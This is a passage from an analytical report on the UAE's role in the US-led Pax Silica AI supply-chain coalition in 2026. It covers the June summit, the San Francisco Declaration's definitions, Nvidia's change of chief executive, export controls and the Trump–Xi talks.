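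The UAE had an easier negotiation over sovereignty than the Philippines, partly because it had already made large concessions through licences. It also owns and finances the buildings, so American investors have less to lose if a future Emirati government changes its mind.

### The June summit

The second Pax Silica summit took place at the US Institute of Peace in Washington on 25 and 26 June, during the ceasefire with Iran. Al Hajeri led a delegation that included Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, along with G42, Core42, MGX and the Emirati telecoms regulator. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Emiratis met the Americans, the EU and ten other member countries, including Qatar, Israel, India and South Korea. Few companies had been on the guest list in Abu Dhabi in January, so their presence in Washington suggests that the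 Emirati government now expected the coalition to bring some business.

The regulator's presence is also notable because the regulator oversees the mobile networks that still contain Huawei equipment, and the Declaration has a clause on trusted networks. The ministry did not report any discussion of Huawei.

Thirty-five countries and regions signed the summit's main document, a joint statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Signatories did not have to be members of the coalition. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) explains that Bahrain's ambassador signed although his country had not joined. Some reports, including part of that article, mistake the 35 signatories for the members of Pax Silica.

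In the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the governments "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. MLex summarised this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The Americans clearly intended this, since Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the text does not reject strict rules, and a government could argue that its safety law promotes investment by making AI more trustworthy.

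The UAE gave up nothing here, because its own policy was already to attract AI companies with light rules. It may gain more from a less noticed passage, in which the governments plan to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack" to partner countries. G42 wants to sell data-centre and cloud services abroad, and American backing would help it in countries where Chinese companies offer the same services for less. The statement does not define the stack or set aside money for the exports.

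That same month, American officials showed that signing the Declaration did not guarantee access to American AI models. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off its newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Officials were worried that the models could fall into the wrong hands. The restriction made no exception for citizens of signatory countries, although the Declaration promises an effort to give them access to the full range of AI technology. It therefore applied to Emiratis, even though Almheiri lists Anthropic among the companies the UAE is investing in.

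A State Department official told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in them, and that the coalition was based on this understanding. Helberg said Washington was managing the release carefully so that its partners did not come under attack. That could justify a delay, but trusted partners might have expected the release to reach them before everyone else.

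On the margins of the summit, Helberg, Al Hajeri and Israel's Erez Eskel held what Helberg called the first trilateral economic dialogue between their countries. Helberg posted a photograph of the three men with their flags and linked the meeting to the Abraham Accords. Jewish Insider mentions no agreement, project or date for another meeting. Still, the UAE met Israel publicly four months into a war that Israel had helped to start, when Emirati officials could have done so quietly.

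Helberg also announced PaxPass, a system that would use pre-approval, cargo verification and AI risk assessment to move AI-related cargo faster. It would start in Panama. Bean thinks the tracking data could also help enforce export controls on chips. The UAE was a natural candidate because it runs some of the world's busiest ports, but Helberg did not announce an Emirati site. He also announced a training programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School, and plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan.

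### What growth means for an early member

In January Al Hajeri presented membership as confirmation that the UAE was a trusted partner. That distinction means less now that the coalition has grown beyond nine signatories to include Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. After Kazakhstan also joined China's WAICO, the State Department objected in a draft letter to membership of rival bodies, which suggests that some American officials also thought the distinction had weakened.

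New members can also compete with the UAE for cloud companies, which had more trusted countries with spare power to choose from in July than in January. Norway, Sweden and Finland have cheap electricity and cool weather, and are far from Iran. India was already receiving inquiries from companies that wanted to move computing out of the Gulf.

The coalition's growth does, however, help the UAE as an investor. Emirati funds could already buy mines in Chile or ports in Greece, but host governments that have signed the same Declaration may be more welcoming, and American agencies may share the cost. The Dutch and German signatures also make the coalition a little more likely to survive a change of president in Washington, because European governments would notice if it disappeared. Both effects are hard to measure, and neither depends much on the UAE having joined in January.

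Middle East AI News argues that by joining early the UAE helped shape supply-chain rules before others fixed them. Little evidence supports this. The founders wrote the Declaration before the UAE signed, and later signatories accepted nearly the same text. The best example of possible UAE influence is G42's Common Operating Picture, a chip-tracking framework that the company offers as a model for other members. If another signatory adopts it, the UAE will have influenced how the coalition works, but none seems to have done so yet.

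The coalition's growth has probably made the UAE's early membership less prestigious without much changing its practical value, which was already small. The UAE obtained chips and easier export rules through bilateral channels, so new signatories to the Declaration do not reduce its access to them.

### Projects with Emirati money or sites

Very few projects under the Pax Silica name have Emirati money or an Emirati site. Mubadala's place in the investor consortium is the clearest case, but the consortium has not announced an investment. Officials often mention other deals alongside Pax Silica, but most predate it or are part of the bilateral relationship.

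| Project | Emirati part | Link to Pax Silica | Known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor consortium | Mubadala is a founding member | Direct | Emirati sum undisclosed; no announced investment |
| G42's chip-tracking framework | G42 develops and runs it | G42 offers it to other members | Pilot |
| US–UAE minerals framework | Both governments to finance projects | Signed separately | No named project |
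| Abu Dhabi AI campus | Site and buildings | Predates it | First 200 megawatts in commissioning |
| ADQ's minerals consortium | State fund ADQ is a partner | Predates it | About $1.8 billion in initial commitments |
| PaxPass | None known | Direct | American funding; starts in Panama |
| Philippine zone | None known | Direct | Governments negotiating terms |

Almheiri's own list of results follows the same pattern. It includes the chips that arrived in May, the campus, Core42's American data centres and Emirati investments in Anthropic and xAI. She also counts a $375 million US Commerce Department award to GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker backed by the Emirati investor Mubadala, to build a factory for quantum-computing chips in the United States. The award is useful to both countries but did not need a coalition.

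Bean wanted concrete investments, offtake agreements or groundbreakings by the coalition's first anniversary on 12 December 2026. The UAE could most easily deliver one of these through the February minerals framework, since the two governments have already agreed on the kinds of financing and where the output should go. They would still have to find a refinery that can make money at prices set largely in China.

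## November 2026: the San Francisco Declaration and Nvidia's change of leadership

On 15 November 2026 the UAE signed its second Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Jacob Helberg had brought ten governments to the city for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. Three days earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for the Abu Dhabi campus. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping four days after the signing. The UAE therefore promised to help keep sensitive technology from hostile actors while Washington's next steps on China were uncertain.

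### Who signed and who did not

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These were the first ten governments to sign the Pax Silica Declaration: the seven founders, then Qatar, the UAE and India. Sweden, the eleventh, did not sign the new declaration, nor did any country that joined after it. Helberg seems to have invited countries by date of joining, without much regard to what each contributes to the supply chain.

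The UAE joined a month too late to be a founder, but by November the State Department was treating it as one. Countries that joined in the summer will have to accept definitions that others have already settled, if they sign the declaration at all. This is the clearest advantage the UAE has had from joining Pax Silica early, although it isn't publicly known whether Emirati officials used it to change any of the wording.

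Fifteen of the 25 signatories that ITIF counted by August did not sign in San Francisco. The Netherlands is the most important of these, because a text about protecting sensitive technology matters most in countries whose companies make chipmaking machines. IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that American officials had presented the Netherlands, Germany and Argentina as valuable new members in June. Taiwan is also absent. Bean counts it as part of the grouping, though it has never signed the Declaration.

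Some Europeans may still sign. A machine-written Chinese summary, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week. The source is weak, and a Chinese state newspaper still counted only nine American partners on 25 November. The EU needed three months to agree on a much vaguer text, so a delay would not be surprising.

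The Philippines did not sign either. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there were protesting against the industrial zone that Helberg wants to build on former American military land. Kazakhstan's absence spared the US an awkward question, because the country also belongs to WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation.

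### The common definitions

The San Francisco Declaration provides the shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that Helberg had found missing in January. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) noted that the State Department's release calls it a "common understanding". The release also uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the earlier Declaration used AI. The new term does not seem to narrow the subject to very advanced systems, because the definitions cover the whole supply chain.

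Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and the means of making them. An item counts as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could give that actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. The first part covers almost everything in the supply chain, so what counts depends mostly on the test of harm. A rack of Nvidia's newest chips would easily meet that test, while a small language model that anyone can already download probably would not.

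Critical infrastructure covers ports, terminals, transport networks, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Infrastructure counts as critical here if disruption, hostile control or unauthorised exposure of data could seriously harm a country's economy or essential services.

The second definition is wider than Abu Dhabi might have liked. Emirati negotiators had an interest in wording that covered data centres but not existing mobile networks and ports. The text the UAE signed covers both, so it includes the networks of e& and du, which use Huawei equipment, and the terminal that China's COSCO runs at Khalifa Port. American officials can now cite a definition that the UAE has endorsed if they want to raise either subject.

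The signatories agreed on which assets deserve protection but did not name the actors they were protecting them from. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not mention China. An Emirati official can therefore accept that a container terminal is critical infrastructure and still maintain that COSCO is an ordinary commercial operator there.

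### What became firmer

Much of the text repeats the Declaration that the UAE signed in January, which the Government of Lithuania has published in full. Both documents mention excessive dependencies, non-market practices, a level playing field and protection from "undue access, influence, or control", but they differ in their details.

| Subject | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | Firmer? |
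|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technology | No definition | Definition by type of item and by possible harm | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | No definition | Definition that includes ports, communications and energy | Yes |
| Enforcement | Governments "understand the importance of cooperation" | Governments favour stronger enforcement of national policies | Somewhat |
| Economic coercion | No mention | Governments recognise the importance of addressing it | In wording only |
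| Access to technology | Governments "will endeavor to provide access" to trusted partners | Governments stress the importance of mutually beneficial access | No, perhaps weaker |
| Follow-up | No bodies | Five proposed working groups | Yes, if the groups meet |
| Money, deadlines, penalties | None | None reported | No |

The row on coercion shows a reversal. Before the December 2025 launch, someone removed the word "coercive" from what seems to have been a draft of the Declaration. Eleven months later the signatories mentioned economic coercion, though they still did not say who practises it. China's export controls on rare earths and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz had probably made the word easier to accept.

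The row on access should interest the UAE most. When the ten governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration, they said they would try to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology. In November, according to Times of Oman, they only stressed that access matters. The difference may come from the newspaper's paraphrase, and neither wording entitles any country to chips. Still, the signatories seem to have become more specific about protecting technology but not about supplying it.

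The tone also changes. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples". Four years earlier, Anwar Gargash had said the UAE had no interest in choosing sides between great powers. This wording commits the UAE to nothing in particular, but its diplomats would have avoided it if they had wanted to look neutral.

### What the UAE would have to do

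Combs says the initiative is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Transfer and misuse call for different measures, and the UAE is better prepared to combat misuse.

Suppose a trader in Dubai buys servers containing restricted American chips and resells them to a company in Shenzhen. American law already forbids this without a licence, even if the trader has never been to the United States. American officials cannot search a Dubai warehouse on their own authority, but Emirati customs officers can, and an Emirati court can punish the trader if Emirati law covers the goods. To act on the San Francisco Declaration, the UAE would need to ensure its own control lists include such servers, inspect more of the cargo passing through its ports, pass on the names of suspicious buyers and prosecute some of them.

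The declaration does not oblige the UAE to do any of this. The governments want stronger enforcement of their own national policies, so Emirati officials would have nothing to enforce where Emirati law has a gap. The UAE had already promised Washington in May 2025 to further align its national security regulations with American ones. That promise is more specific than anything in the declaration, and chip sales give Washington a way to insist on it.

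Chips can be misused without being shipped anywhere, for example when a Chinese customer hides its identity and rents computers in Abu Dhabi. G42's checks and tracking pilot cover only its own machines, and a smaller cloud company in Dubai may have no comparable system. The UAE could show that the new text had changed something by requiring every operator of advanced chips to check and record its customers, which would make G42's voluntary practice a legal requirement.

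The definition also includes knowledge, which is harder still to control because engineers carry it in their heads. Abu Dhabi recruits researchers from all over the world, including China, and could hardly run its AI university if it treated each of them as a possible source of leaks. A government can restrict access to particular laboratories or projects, much as G42 screens staff who work with American chips. The UAE does not seem to have announced any plan to go further since the signing.

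### The five working groups

The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The signatories have proposed five working groups to do this but have apparently not yet set them up.

The group on policy frameworks would promote rules that favour innovation, and the group on adoption would encourage important industries to use the technology. Both build on the statement that 35 governments signed at the June summit. The UAE can easily take part, since it already prefers light regulation and wants customers for its data centres.

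A third group would handle supply-chain cooperation. The UAE and the United States could use it to find partners for the minerals projects they agreed in February to finance. A standing group of officials might connect a mine in one signatory country with a refinery in another and buyers in a third faster than occasional summits do.

The fourth group is called "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs". Bureaucracy Times says it covers secure industrial hubs, which would presumably include the zone in the Philippines and the Fort Foundry One park in Israel. The UAE would be a natural host because it has large ports and long experience of running free zones with their own business rules. Its officials might also have useful advice for Helberg, whose request for special legal status was poorly received in Manila.

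The last group, on security and resilience, matters most to Abu Dhabi. G42 could offer the group its tracking framework as a common standard. Emirati officials could also ask the group to plan for recovery after an attack like the one on Amazon's data centres in March. It is unclear whether "resilience" in the group's title covers missile and drone attacks or only theft, sabotage and shortages.

Pax Silica's funding remains uncertain. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the planned $250 million American fund Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent. The public listing for the cargo-tracking project in Panama shows total funding of $0, although the department has spoken of up to $50 million. The $0 figure may be a clerical matter. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed any award by 17 November, three months after applications closed.

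The Panama project could eventually reach the UAE, because the department told applicants that the sum also covers possible expansion to other countries. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify suspicious shipments. The UAE would need something similar to catch restricted chips among its re-exports. But Emirati officials would have to decide how much of their trade data to share with Americans, and a busy port has commercial reasons to keep it private.

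### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of two extramarital affairs, one with a suspected Chinese spy and the other with an Nvidia employee, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim leader of the company he had co-founded in 1993. Trump had stood by Huang earlier that week and said he believed Huang had not known about the alleged espionage. Nobody seems to have reported a link between the affair and any chip deal in the Gulf.

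The resignation still worried Gulf governments because they depend heavily on Nvidia. G42 and its partners planned Stargate UAE around Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hancock reports that Humain, a Saudi company, announced plans in November 2025 to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 17 times the number the Commerce Department authorised for it the same day. Other American companies make AI chips, but most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching takes time.

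The July rule made this dependence more important in one way. When G42 needed a licence for every shipment, American officials decided how many chips it could have. It can now buy without a licence until April 2027, so its supply depends more on whether Nvidia chooses to serve it ahead of other customers, a question Gulf buyers could previously take to Huang.

Two analysts who spoke to Hancock disagreed mildly about how much Huang's departure matters. Mohammed Soliman, who has long defended the chip partnership, called the relationship "pretty solid and institutional" because the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. He expected the direction to stay the same but thought the Gulf had lost its "main driver". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on Huang's personal role. Huang had promoted sovereign AI himself and had his own relationships with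 Gulf leaders, which Winter-Levy thought would be hard to replace quickly. *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, 2026) also reported that analysts thought AI diplomacy could become tricky without him.

Huang's access to Trump probably mattered at least as much to the Gulf as his access to its rulers. He had grown close to the president over two years. On 19 November 2025 he attended the US–Saudi Investment Forum with Trump and the Saudi crown prince, and the Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain hours later. The timing doesn't prove that he secured the approvals, since officials must have prepared them in advance. But Gulf buyers have lost an advocate who shared their aims and could call the White House.

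Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but make fewer "splashy announcements" and pay more attention to end-use checks, which cover where its chips will go, who will run them and for what purpose. His forecast seems right. An interim leader from the finance department has little reason to cancel profitable orders. After a scandal about Chinese espionage, she also has good reason to avoid another about smuggled chips.

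Stricter checks would have little effect on G42, which already screens its staff and records who controls its chips. They would be harder on smaller Emirati companies, which still need licences and may lack the paperwork a cautious supplier would want. Nvidia could ask for more than the law requires, and Emirati buyers could not appeal to a regulator against those extra demands.

Congress might go further. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, used the scandal to urge colleagues to pass three chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted controls in the annual defence bill. Two of the three bills mainly concern China. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to American adversaries, and the Match Act covers chipmaking machines. The third, the Chip Security Act, would affect the UAE directly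 because it includes location checks on chips abroad, but it might help G42 by imposing on competitors a burden that G42 has already accepted.

Hancock identifies a more immediate fear among Gulf governments, that the upheaval will slow the administration's export approvals. Congress has limited direct power over licences because the executive branch issues them. For G42, the danger would come in April 2027, when Commerce has to decide whether to renew the company's approval. Officials who have spent the winter answering questions about Chinese spies may ask for more conditions than they would have in October.

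So far these are only forecasts. By 19 November, a week after the resignation, nobody had reported a change to any Gulf deal. No reports of cancelled or delayed orders seem to have appeared since, and Khazna announced in December that it had finished the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. This is encouraging for the UAE but not conclusive, because Nvidia agrees on large deliveries months in advance and a new permanent chief executive could still change the company's priorities.

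### The Trump–Xi talks and the value of trusted status

Beijing sharply criticized the San Francisco Declaration, but its response was mild in substance. According to 金融界, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said on 16 November that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form exclusive "small circles". Nine days later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the declaration a blockade of the AI supply chain and argued that excluding China would cost the signatories' own companies markets. Neither statement threatened the UAE or any other US partner.

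Between these two statements, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, AI would remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement included that agreement. In September, the two governments had set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They do not seem to have announced any change in chip sales.

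Guardrails of this kind would do little to change the UAE's position, because two rivals can agree to keep people in charge of their weapons and still compete for customers in the Gulf. If they also eased export controls, the UAE would feel the effects, both good and bad.

Trusted status is valuable because others lack it. As long as Washington lets China buy only older chips such as the H200, a policy that the Elcano Royal Institute calls the "moving gap", G42 can offer its customers newer chips than a Chinese cloud company can. If Trump let Nvidia sell its latest products in China, Alibaba might install them in its Dubai data centres and compete with Core42 on equal terms. Chinese buyers would also bid for the same limited supply of chips.

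The same easing would remove much of the reason for policing the UAE. Customers who can buy chips openly don't need smugglers, and if a Chinese company can own computers in Shanghai, it matters less whether it also rents them in Abu Dhabi. Washington could then relax the tracking, the customer checks and the pressure to avoid Chinese partners. G42 would have spent years and a lot of money on safeguards that had lost most of their purpose, but the UAE as a whole wants chips and customers more than exclusivity, so it might well benefit overall.

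An easing would also weaken the US demand that countries choose sides. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that the State Department was preparing this demand in August. Three months later, Trump was discussing joint guardrails with Xi. If those talks make progress, Emirati diplomats could reasonably ask why they should not attend WAICO meetings as observers when Americans are negotiating with its founder.

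The UAE's legal advantages would probably survive an easing of US-China tensions better than its membership of Pax Silica would, because the official reasons for those advantages have little to do with China. The coalition's members, by contrast, joined to rely less on Chinese supply chains, and some would lose interest if China lifted its mineral controls and the United States stopped asking them to turn down Chinese business.

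If US-China relations worsened instead, trusted status would become more valuable, and Washington would demand more in return for it. It could ask the UAE to apply the new definitions to Huawei's masts and COSCO's terminal. Abu Dhabi is better off with the two powers competing but still talking than with either extreme, because it gets American chips that China cannot buy and keeps most of its Chinese business. However, Abu Dhabi has little influence over how long this situation lasts.
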